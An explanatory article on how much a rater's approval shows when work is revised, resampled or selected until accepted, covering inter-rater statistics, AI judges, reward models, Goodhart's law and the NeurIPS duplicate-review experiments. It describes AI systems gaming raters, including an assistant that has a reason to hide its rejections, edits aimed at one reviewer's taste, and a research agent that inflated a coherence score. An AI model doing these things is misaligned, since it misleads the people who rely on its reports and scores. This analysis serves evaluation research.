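# How much one reviewer's approval shows when work is revised until it is accepted

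## What a reviewer's approval measures

Peer review, grading and much of the training of AI models depend on raters, the people or models whose scores or verdicts decide whether a piece of work passes. After a rejection, the producer can often try again. Authors answer a referee's comments and resubmit, students hand in second drafts, and developers train language models (the systems behind chatbots) over many rounds to produce whatever a rater scores highly. The final approval is evidence about the work, but its strength depends on why the rater gave it. The work may have passed because of merits that anyone would recognise, one rater's preferences, or luck.

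Suppose an assistant drafts a report for a single reviewer, who rejects five versions and accepts the sixth. An equally competent second reviewer who read the accepted version, without knowing about the other five, would probably like it somewhat less than the first reviewer did. How much less depends on what went into the first reviewer's score.

### The parts of a score

The usual way to study raters is to write each score as a sum:

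*score = overall average + shared quality + severity + rater-specific taste + occasion noise*

Shared quality is the part of a judgment on which suitable raters would agree on average. If the sixth draft corrects a mistake in the budget, the second reviewer will credit the correction too. Severity is how harshly a reviewer judges all work, regardless of the particular report. A harsh reviewer takes a point off everything. Rater-specific taste is the part of one rater's opinion of a piece of work that persists over time but that other raters do not share. For example, the first reviewer may like recommendations on page one, and the assistant may have moved them there by the fourth draft. The second reviewer may prefer to see the evidence first. Occasion noise is the part of a judgment that would change if the same reviewer read the same draft again, for example when she had not just finished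 a much worse one.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) use the same sum in *Intraclass correlation*, with terms for the subject, the rater's bias, the interaction between subject and rater, and residual error. In *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call severity "level noise" and taste "pattern noise". The strategy+business article *How noisy is your company* explains both labels.

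Separating a reviewer's taste from occasion noise requires the same reviewer to score the same work twice. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, fitted a version of the sum above to reviewers' scores at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, but had to combine taste and noise in one term because no reviewer had scored the same paper twice. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, participants rated faces twice. For how dominant a face looked, a participant's two ratings correlated at 0.62, and different participants' ratings correlated at 0.37. In that sum, 0.37 of the variation is shared, 0.25 (the difference between the correlations) is lasting taste, and the remaining 0.38 is occasion noise. For gender, the two correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, so taste accounted for little of the variation.

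In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve AI judges (language models instructed to grade) score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, which is enough to estimate every term. Differences among the essays and their set topics accounted for 60% of the variation in scores, severity for 17%, taste for 15% and repeat noise for 8%. Leaving out severity, the essays and the faces compare as follows.

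| Judgement | Shared | Taste | Occasion noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance of a face | 37% | 25% | 38% |
| Gender of a face | 79% | 8% | 13% |
| Essay quality, AI judges | 72% | 18% | 9% |

It is hard to say where a business report would fall in this table. The essay row counts everything that twelve language models agree on as shared, including mistakes they all make, and human reviewers may well repeat their own judgments less exactly than software does. Sibony gave McKinsey Quarterly a much lower figure for workplace performance reviews, saying that only about a quarter of a rating relates to the person's actual performance.

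### From a score to a yes or no

A reviewer reaches a verdict by comparing a score with a threshold, which discards most of the information in the score. In the NeurIPS instructions that Cortes and Lawrence reprint, a 6 out of 10 meant marginally above the acceptance threshold and a 5 meant marginally below it. A slightly more lenient reading can get a paper just below the threshold accepted, but it makes no difference to a paper that would have passed anyway.

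A judge's severity in effect moves the pass mark for all work at once. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 out of 1000 and looked at Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap judges. Of all the essays, 56% passed on the human reference score but failed under Nova Lite. Subtracting the judge's average offset, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, cut that to 10%, but another 16% now passed under Nova Lite despite failing on the human score. Severity is therefore fairly easy to correct for, but about a quarter of the verdicts still disagreed with the human reference.

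Some invented numbers show what one verdict is worth to a second reader. Let shared quality make up half of the variation in reviewers' scores, taste 30% and occasion noise 20%, with no differences in severity and a bar that half of all drafts clear. If each part follows a bell curve, a draft that passed on its only submission has about an 80% chance of a second yes from the same reviewer on another day, and a 67% chance of a yes from a colleague. The colleague would have approved 50% of drafts anyway. (Revising until a yes arrives changes these odds, which is the subject of the next section.)

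### Measuring agreement

Four statistics recur in research on raters. The simplest is the correlation between two raters' scores, which is 1 when the scores plotted against each other fall on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no straight-line relation. It does not measure differences in severity. If a reviewer marks every report two points below her colleague, their scores still have a correlation of 1. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn against using correlation in place of a proper agreement measure. In Sunkavalli's data, each of the twelve judges' scores had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, but the judges' average scores differed by as much as 219 points.

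The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For raters, it is the share of variation in scores that comes from shared quality, which is what inter-rater reliability usually means. An ICC of 1 means scores differ only because the pieces of work differ, and an ICC of 0 means one rater's score doesn't help predict another's. Liljequist and colleagues distinguish an "absolute agreement" form, which counts differences in rater severity as error, from a "consistency" form, which leaves them out. For a single score from a single judge, Sunkavalli's variance components give an ICC of 0.60 for absolute agreement and 0.72 for consistency. Absolute agreement is the relevant form when work must meet a fixed standard, and consistency is enough when only the ranking matters.

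For yes-or-no verdicts the common choice is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Correcting for chance can make kappa much lower than the raw agreement rate. The following example has two reviewers and 100 reports, with counts from Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*.

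| | B approves | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A approves** | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| **A rejects** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The reviewers agree on 85 of the 100 reports. But A approves 90% and B approves 85%, so two people approving at random at those rates would both approve 76.5% of reports and both reject 1.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.78, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or 0.32. If there were instead 40 joint approvals, 45 joint rejections and 15 disagreements split 9 and 6, raw agreement would still be 85%, but chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.70.

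Shankar and Bangdiwala treat the low value as a paradox and recommend another statistic, which gives the first table 0.82. For somebody holding a single approval, though, kappa is the more useful warning. In the first table B approves 89% of what A approved, against 85% of reports in general, so A's yes has told B almost nothing. In the second, B approves 82% of what A approved, against 46% in general. (A's rejections in the first table are another matter: B rejects half of them, against 15% overall.)

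AI judges show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 of them with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers. The judge with the highest kappa, 0.51, matched the humans 85% of the time. Chance correction cannot account for all of that difference, because the percentage leaves out the pairs that humans called a tie and kappa includes them.

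Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to numerical scores as well as categories, and to data with gaps. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement that random scoring would produce. Again, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while a negative value suggests that raters systematically oppose each other. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) reports the convention that an alpha of 0.80 or more is satisfactory and one from 0.67 to 0.79 supports only tentative conclusions.

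Each of these numbers depends on how much the pieces of work differ, as well as on the raters. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72% and varied only the spread of quality among the answers. A related reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A reviewer who reliably tells good reports from bad ones in a mixed pile may therefore have very little reliability when choosing between the fifth and sixth drafts of the same report, because those drafts differ so little.

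### Agreement without correctness

Reliability is whether raters agree with each other or with themselves, while validity is whether they are right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both picked papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and choose badly. A single rater can also be consistent and wrong. One of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, had a repeat reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench. But when the researchers showed it every pair of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in one particular position about 69% of the time, where a judge with no position bias would have done so 50% of the time.

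Averaging raters' scores does not remove a shared bias, which is an error that many raters make in the same direction. In the sum of score parts, a shared bias is counted as shared quality, so it can't be distinguished from merit. If both reviewers of the report mistake confident prose for sound analysis, the second will approve the sixth draft for the same bad reason as the first reviewer did. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh, Cho and colleagues, 2023) found a bias of this sort in a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, where evaluators of peer reviews favoured reviews with useless extra length.

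AI judges can be highly accurate and still share a large bias. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models, each from a different company, that picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. The models' errors correlated at 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also reports that AI judges agree with one another more than with the reference labels. High agreement among such judges is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Detecting the shared bias requires an outside standard, such as answers known to be correct, because an agreement statistic computed from the judges' scores alone will not reveal it.

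Reliability limits validity in one sense, since a verdict that changes at random between readings cannot follow anything closely. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) nevertheless argues that, for AI judges, neither property limits the other. It objects that reliability tests mostly make edits that should not change the verdict. They seldom check whether the verdict changes when an edit alters the text's meaning, which is the check that matters for a report in its sixth draft.

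### Reward models and AI judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so AI developers often use a model in their place. One substitute is a reward model, which predicts which output a rater would prefer. Developers train it on people's comparisons of pairs of outputs until it tends to give the preferred output the higher score. It can then score millions of new outputs without human raters, and developers train a second model to produce outputs that score well. The other substitute is an AI judge, a general language model that receives the work with written instructions and replies with a score or a choice. Developers often use both in one pipeline. For example, an AI judge's choice between two responses can be used to train another model, as Hossain and colleagues describe.

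Scores from reward models and AI judges have the same components as a human rater's, but in different proportions. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so it has almost no occasion noise. An AI judge's noise depends heavily on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. In Sunkavalli's tests, temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge. Severity and taste remain, and they can shift when the supplier updates the model. The average score for the same essays fell by 133 points out of 1000 between versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. A reward model trained on many people's preferences learns what they have in common, including their shared biases, and adds errors of its own where it had few training examples. Because it is so consistent, a quirk that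 raises its score once will continue to raise it throughout revision.

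## How retrying and revising change the evidence

The assistant in the last section got its approval on the sixth attempt. How much that approval shows depends on what the assistant did between attempts. It may have resubmitted the same draft each time, hoping the reviewer would judge it differently. It may have discarded each rejected draft and started from scratch. It may have written several drafts and asked her to pick the best, or read her comments and changed whatever she objected to. The report ends up approved in every case, but the strength of the evidence has to be calculated differently, and in some cases the approval comes with evidence against the report.

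### Sending the same work back

Suppose a reviewer passes good work 60% of the time and bad work 20% of the time, and that each reading is independent of the others. A pass on the first try is then three times as probable for good work as for bad. This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds that the work is good. If the odds were even before the review, a ratio of 3 makes it 75% likely that the work is good. A ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

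Work that passes on the second try has already failed once. Good work fails 40% of the time and bad work 80%, so each rejection halves the odds that the work is good.

| First pass comes on | Good work | Bad work | Likelihood ratio | Chance the work is good, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try 1 | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| Try 2 | 24% | 16% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Try 3 | 9.6% | 12.8% | 0.75 | 43% |
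| Try 4 | 3.8% | 10.2% | 0.38 | 27% |
| Try 5 | 1.5% | 8.2% | 0.19 | 16% |
| Any of the five | 99% | 67% | 1.5 | 60% |

The final approval always multiplies the odds that the report is good by 3. After two rejections, that no longer outweighs the rejections, and a report that passes on its sixth reading has only a 9% chance of being good. Somebody who knows only that the report passed within five tries has to average over the rows, which gives a factor of about 1.5. If the assistant could try ten times, the factor drops to 1.1, because nearly every report passes eventually. The number of rejections is therefore worth asking about, and an assistant that wants the report accepted has a reason not to volunteer it.

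All of this assumes that the reviewer forgets her opinion between readings. In fact, as the last section described, her taste lasts and only occasion noise changes from one reading to the next. Suppose her opinion of a draft never changes, and she passes drafts she likes on 90% of readings and drafts she dislikes on 10%. If she likes 62.5% of good drafts and 12.5% of bad ones, the overall pass rates are still 60% and 20%, and a pass on the first try still has a ratio of 3. But a rejection followed by a pass now has a ratio of exactly 1, because that sequence is equally likely whether she likes the draft or not.

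Her lasting opinion of a draft also limits what repeated approval can show. If her readings were independent, two passes in a row would give a ratio of 9 and three would give 27. Here two passes give 4.6 and a hundred give 5, because repeated passes only establish that she likes the draft, and she likes good drafts five times as often as bad ones. Without occasion noise, she would give the same verdict on every resubmission.

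*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) models AI judges by giving each answer its own lasting chance of acceptance. The model ranges from repeated calls to a judge being independent to every call repeating the first verdict. The data come from eight AI judges and 11,015 wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. A judge picked at random accepted a wrong answer about half the time, so if the judges' errors were independent, only about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by that many. Because these were different judges, the difference shows a bias they share rather than one judge's taste.

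### Writing new work until something passes

Now let the assistant discard each rejected draft and write another from scratch, to the same standard. Call the share of its drafts that are good *g*, and keep the pass rates at 60% and 20%. For any draft that passes,

*chance that it is good = 0.6g / (0.6g + 0.2(1 − g))*

and the number of tries does not appear in the formula. The earlier rejections fell on other drafts, so they reveal nothing about this one. If half of the drafts are good, an accepted draft is good 75% of the time, whether it was the first or the sixtieth.

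If only a tenth of drafts are good, 25% of approved drafts are good, and no amount of retrying improves that share. Retrying does make an approval more likely. Each draft has a 24% chance of passing, so the assistant has a 75% chance of an approval within five drafts and a 99.6% chance within twenty. Iyengar writes the chance of ending up with a correct answer as the chance that the verifier accepts anything multiplied by the precision of its acceptances, which is 25% here. *Odds Law* (2026) states the same result in terms of odds. One acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the true-acceptance rate over the false-acceptance rate, here 3, however the answer was produced.

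The result requires the reviewer's standard to stay fixed. A reviewer who tires and accepts the sixth draft on a weaker standard has changed the pass rates, probably more for bad drafts than for good ones. The result also requires that the person relying on the approval already knows g, and usually nobody does. Five rejections in a row should happen only 8% of the time to an assistant if half of its drafts are good, and 25% of the time if a tenth are. The rejections are therefore evidence about the assistant, or about how hard the assignment is, and so about the draft that finally passed.

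Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, worked this out for computer programs. A language model writes programs until one passes a short list of tests, and a longer, hidden list shows whether that program is correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, they divided the problems into easy ones (58% of problems, with 87% of attempts correct) and hard ones (42% of problems, with 13% of attempts correct). They modeled the short tests as accepting every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. These values give the following results.

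| Program accepted on | Chance, before that attempt, that the problem is easy | Chance that the accepted program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | 58% | 84% |
| Attempt 2 | 17% | 58% |
| Attempt 3 | 3% | 42% |
| Attempt 4 | 0.5% | 38% |

An accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy problem and 37% of the time on a hard one, regardless of the number of attempts. The table shows a decline only because we don't know which kind of problem each program is for. Programs for easy problems are accepted early, so a program accepted later is more likely to be for a hard one.

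One attempt per problem yields 56 correct and 11 incorrect accepted programs per 100 problems. Unlimited attempts yield 72 correct and 28 incorrect, so the retries add slightly more wrong programs than right ones. Whether retrying is worthwhile depends on how much harm a hidden bug does. In experiments on real generated programs, Stroebl and colleagues found that if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing is free. The rate of wrong acceptances climbed steeply with the number of attempts for some models and gradually for others, and they could not explain the difference. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes a related shift when developers collect accepted answers as training material. More tries bring in more answers from problems that the model can hardly solve,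 although the chance that a given accepted answer is wrong does not formally depend on the number of tries.

The pass rates can change too. Iyengar compared 17 models on the same programming problems and found that the short tests passed 1.5% of the incorrect programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. A better programmer's mistakes are harder to catch, though accepted programs from the stronger models were still more often correct because those models made fewer mistakes. Because pass rates can differ this much between authors, a likelihood ratio measured on one author's drafts can't simply be applied to another's.

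### Keeping the best of n

If the assistant writes sixteen drafts and the reviewer keeps her favourite, the winning draft has to beat the other fifteen rather than meet a fixed standard. The effective standard therefore rises with the number of drafts. This is called best-of-n selection, and developers often use it with language models because it needs no training.

In this example, shared quality makes up 30% of the variance in a reviewer's scores across drafts, her taste 40% and occasion noise 30%. A second reviewer's scores with the same proportions would correlate with hers at 0.3. Later sections report measured correlations. We also assume that the three parts are independent and that each follows a bell curve. Each part then contributes to a high score, on average, in proportion to its share of the variance. If a draft scores *z* standard deviations above her average, on average 0.3*z*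 of that comes from shared quality, 0.4*z* from her taste and 0.3*z* from luck.

The highest of sixteen independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The apparent gain therefore splits like this:

| Part of the score | Share of variance | Part of the gain | Who would report it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared quality | 30% | 0.53 | Any suitable reviewer |
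| Taste | 40% | 0.71 | The same reviewer |
| Occasion noise | 30% | 0.53 | Nobody |
| Total | 100% | 1.77 | |

The guiding rater sees a gain of 1.77. If she reread the winning draft a month later, she would expect to see a gain of 1.24, and a held-out rater would expect to see 0.53. All three figures rise with more drafts. With 1,000 drafts, the guiding rater sees 3.24 and the held-out rater sees 0.97, which is still 30% of the guiding rater's figure. In this model, choosing from more drafts never makes the report worse, but the approval overstates the improvement by a larger amount.

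Statisticians call the drop on a second measurement regression to the mean. Animal breeders have used the same equation for most of a century, with heritability in place of inter-rater reliability, to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will show. Decision analysts call the effect the optimizer's curse, a name from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The paper shows that a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options without bias and picks the highest estimate should still expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate, because an option is more likely to come first if its estimate happened to be too high.

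Smith and Winkler give an example with three options, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. If all three options are really worth zero, the highest estimate will still average 0.85, all of it error. The average error is smaller when the options differ in value, because the best one then wins more often. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average error of 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and 0.21 when they are 2 apart. The original article gave much lower figures because of an error in the simulation. Two late drafts of one report differ little, so which one is chosen depends mostly on errors in judging them.

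The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in a post also called *The optimizer's curse*, points out that picking the favourite is still a fine decision, but the estimate of its value comes out too optimistic. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, with noisier estimates pulled further. In the example, that means multiplying the reviewer's 1.77 by 0.3.

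The multiplication works only if the 0.3 is a correlation across drafts of the same report, but published figures often come from quite different items. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), an AI judge scored four candidate answers to each of 5,000 questions. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Much of the overall agreement was about which questions tended to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between four answers to one question. The simple model predicts that such a judge captures 27% of what perfect selection would gain, but it captured 21%. At least part of the shortfall must come from ties, since the judge gave two answers the same score in 67% of comparisons.

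The independence assumption can also fail. If the reviewer's taste runs against quality, so that what pleases her tends to annoy her colleagues, less than 30% carries over. If some drafts have noisier scores than others, selection favours the noisy ones. The bell-curve assumption matters most at the extremes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that errors with heavier tails can make the highest-scoring items worse. For language models selected by a learned reward, however, the bell curve seems to be a decent approximation. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the gains grew much as they would if developers were using noisy information to pick among independent bell-curve draws. The 0.53 still includes any shared bias.

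Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in systems that improve themselves. A language model rewrites its own instructions, tries each rewrite on a small set of questions with known answers, and keeps whichever scores best. The small set serves as the guiding rater. Because the same questions are used in every round, their peculiarities consistently favor certain rewrites, as a reviewer's taste would. Another 600 questions served as the held-out rater. GEPA, a widely used program of this kind, reported a gain of 38.8 percentage points on a question-sorting task when it selected with sixteen questions, but the real gain was 19.2. On a task that sorts bank customers' queries, the reported gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. With 256 questions, the reported and real gains were within 3 points of each other.

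Many such loops test one change at a time and keep it if the score goes up. This can make the work steadily worse even though every step looks like progress. Suppose a rewrite lowers true performance by one unit, and the test's error has a standard deviation of one unit. The test will wrongly show an improvement 16% of the time, and the gain it reports in those cases will average about half a unit. Hu and Tang found that after the first round only 4% to 39% of proposed rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting, so a loop that has been running for a while is normally in a situation close to this example.

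### Goodhart's law

People often call all of these problems Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and the remedy depends on which one is at work.

Best-of-n is an example of regressional Goodhart, where selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as the goal plus normally distributed noise, select whatever scores above a threshold, and note that the problem affects every inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart to correct, since Bayesian shrinkage like that described above accounts for it.

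Extremal Goodhart is harder to predict. It occurs when selection reaches items so unlike the usual ones that the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. Similarly, a reviewer's preference for short reports may favor better ones among ordinary drafts, because concise authors tend to think clearly, but the shortest of ten thousand drafts may be short because it omits the findings. A correlation of 0.3 measured on ordinary drafts would not reveal this, and the multiplication above would then be wrong by an unknown amount.

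Causal and adversarial Goodhart require someone to do more than select. In causal Goodhart, intervening on the measure breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher alters the marks instead of teaching. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better only because informative answers are usually long, and a developer who then selects for length gets longer answers that are no better. Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims, such as an assistant that wants approval more than it wants a good report. Both are possible once the assistant can respond to what the reviewer wants.

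### Revising on the rater's comments

In best-of-n, the reviewer can only pick among drafts that the assistant wrote without knowing her taste. If she comments on a draft instead, the assistant learns what she likes and can focus on the changes that most easily raise her score.

Suppose the report needs ten more points to pass. Each unit of improvement in quality adds 1 point to the reviewer's score, and each unit of change to suit her taste, such as moving the recommendations to page one, adds 2. For each kind of change, the work required rises with the square of the number of units, because the assistant makes the easy changes first.

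| Plan | Effort on quality | Effort on taste | Points from quality | Points from taste | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Taste only | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Cheapest mix | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 20 |

Suppose revision raises a reviewer's score by 10 points, and a unit of editing to suit the reviewer's taste adds twice as many points as a unit of editing for quality. Suppose also that the effort each kind of editing takes grows with the square of its amount. Total effort is lowest when a little more effort would add the same number of points through either kind, which here means doing twice as much editing for taste as for quality. Taste then supplies 8 of the 10 points, and a held-out reviewer who doesn't share it would score the work only 2 points higher. In general, if quality edits add *a* points per unit and taste edits add *b*, the share of the gain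 that comes from quality is *a*² / (*a*² + *b*²).

The estimate that quality supplies one-fifth of the gain assumes that cost rises with the square of effort. That is a convenient middle case, and nobody has measured the real curve for reports. If cost rises with the cube of effort, quality supplies 26% of the gain, because the easy edits run out sooner. If it rises with the power 1.5, quality supplies 11%, and if every unit of effort has the same cost, the assistant puts all its effort into taste. Whenever quality gets some of the effort, its share of the gain is smaller than its share of the effort.

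This calculation does not include inter-rater reliability, so a reviewer's record of agreement with her colleagues offers little protection. She may agree with them closely on ordinary drafts because those drafts vary a lot in quality and hardly at all in the things that only she cares about. If those things are easy to change, an assistant that knows about them can still gain most of its score by changing them. This does not require bad faith, since an assistant that tries each suggested change and keeps those that raise the score most for the least work will arrive at the same mix of changes.

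The held-out reviewer may also see no gain. This happens if each point earned through taste lowers everyone else's score by a quarter of a point, perhaps because most readers wanted the evidence before the recommendations. The 8 points of taste then cancel the 2 points of quality, so a report that rose by ten points with one reviewer is no better for the rest, and with a slightly higher penalty it is worse.

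*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI research agent that did this with a numerical score. The agent sorted items into a hierarchy of groups and was scored partly on how coherent the groups were. It raised coherence by creating more and smaller groups, until those at the deep levels held one item each and the hierarchy was unusable. The engineers limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. Even so, none of 15 runs, totaling more than 150 iterations, met all three final criteria at once.

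The guiding rater's own scores cannot show how much of a gain came from better quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves a version of this for AI judges that compare items in pairs. In one judge's comparisons alone, an item's quality is perfectly confounded with the judge's preference for how it is presented, and separating the two requires an assumption or outside information. Among the fifteen judges tested, cheap ones strongly preferred longer text and the leading ones had no preference for it, so the size of the problem has to be checked for each judge.

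### When the comments name real faults

The same arithmetic can favour revision. Much of the work of improving a report is finding out what is wrong with it, and a reviewer who points out a total that doesn't add up has already done that work. If her comments make quality edits the ones that are twice as effective, the mix of edits that takes the least effort reverses, and four-fifths of the gain comes through quality.

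Good comments also change how the earlier rejections should count. In this example, the same reviewer still passes 60% of good work and 20% of bad work, her readings are independent, and the first draft is equally likely to be good or bad. But now her comments turn half of the bad drafts into good ones after each rejection, and revision never makes a good draft bad.

| First pass comes on | Same draft each time | Half of bad drafts repaired each round |
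|---|---|---|
| Try 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Try 2 | 60% | 86% |
| Try 3 | 43% | 90% |
| Try 6 | 9% | 95% |

Each entry is the chance that the accepted draft is good. The verdicts are the same in both columns, but five rejections count heavily against a draft that never changed and hardly at all against one that was repaired after each rejection. If revision repairs one in four bad drafts, the repairs exactly offset the evidence from each rejection, and an approved draft has a 75% chance of being good in any round. Whether a real reviewer's comments fix more than a quarter of bad drafts has to be measured, and the answer probably varies a great deal with the reviewer and the round.

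Hu and Tang have evidence on both sides of that distinction. In their loops, the model that rewrites the instructions sees examples of questions that the current version got wrong, which comes about as close as feedback can to naming a real fault. When the loop started from a one-sentence instruction, a current small model's held-out accuracy rose by 37 to 39 points on the question-sorting task and by 13 to 15 on the banking task. Nearly all of the gain came in the first round of rewriting.

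They then restarted the loop from an instruction that was already competent. The feedback was of the same kind, but only 5% of the rewrites on the question-sorting task improved accuracy, and the average rewrite lowered it by 14 points. In the four runs they had planned, which used sixteen questions for selection, the loops' reported gains were 12.5 points on question sorting and 14.1 on banking. But held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on question sorting and did not change on banking.

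## Two committees judging the same conference papers

The worked examples so far have assumed a figure for how well one reviewer's opinion predicts another's. In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the program committee of the NeurIPS conference, measured something close to it by having a random tenth of the submissions reviewed twice. They split the reviewers at random into two committees and divided the area chairs (senior researchers who oversee the reviews and recommend decisions) by hand, so that both committees covered the same fields. Each paper had at least three reviewers on each committee. The reviewers did not know which papers were duplicates, although the area chairs did. Of the 170 papers chosen, 166 completed the process.

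| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepts** | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| **Committee 2 rejects** | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| **Total** | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would disagree on 37.5%, since each of the two ways to disagree has a probability of 0.25 × 0.75. Careful reading by several experts therefore removed slightly less than a third of the disagreement expected from random selection. Cohen's kappa for the table is 0.33.

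Eric Price, a computer scientist who attended the conference, explained in a blog post that week why a 26% disagreement rate is worse than it sounds. Each committee accepted only 43 or 44 papers, so with 43 split decisions, Committee 2 accepted only 51% of the papers that Committee 1 had accepted, and Committee 1 accepted only 50% of Committee 2's. Random selection would have repeated about 25%. In Communications of the ACM, John Langford used the term "arbitrariness" for the share of acceptances that a second review would reverse. His estimate of about 60%, like Price's 57%, assumed that the committees had accepted about 22% of the papers. They had in fact accepted 26%, which lowers arbitrariness to just under 50%. The sample is small, however, and a Bayesian analysis by Cortes and Lawrence estimates that between 38% and 64% of acceptances would repeat.

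The committees agreed more often on rejections than on acceptances. Each rejected about 82% of the papers that the other had rejected. Some of that agreement is expected by chance, because if both committees rejected three-quarters of papers at random, each would reject 75% of the papers that the other had rejected.

### The 2021 repeat

The program chairs of NeurIPS 2021 repeated the experiment when the conference had more than five times as many submissions. They drew a separate pair of committees for each duplicated paper and did not tell the committees that a second copy existed (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

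| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Split decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions expected at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances the other committee reversed | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejections the other committee reversed | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 580 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, which count here as rejections by both committees. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, and one accepted 18% of the papers the other rejected, almost exactly as in 2014. The conference's growth had apparently not made its decisions noisier. Some authors put less effort into answering the reviewers who liked their paper less, which is a flaw in the design. In 50 cases they answered only the more favorable committee,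 but the conference accepted just two of those papers, so this can explain very few of the disagreements.

The committees agreed least about which papers were best. NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and selects a few for talks, called orals and spotlights. One set of committees picked 29 of the duplicated papers for talks and the other set picked 25, with only 3 papers on both lists. Of these 54 selections, the other committee rejected 26, though none of the six orals. A paper that one committee picked for a talk therefore had a 52% chance of acceptance by the other, only slightly higher than the 49% chance for a paper accepted as an ordinary poster.

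### Why stricter selection is more arbitrary

Area chairs in 2021 could mark decisions that might move up or down a level. Beygelzimer and colleagues used those marks to work out what would have happened if the conference had been stricter or more lenient.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Acceptances reversed | Reversed if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
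| Without the weaker posters | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| With the stronger rejects | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

Stricter selection would raise arbitrariness even if both committees chose papers at random, because two short random lists seldom overlap. But the committees' advantage over random selection also shrinks, from 35% fewer reversals at the actual acceptance rate to 8% fewer for orals and spotlights.

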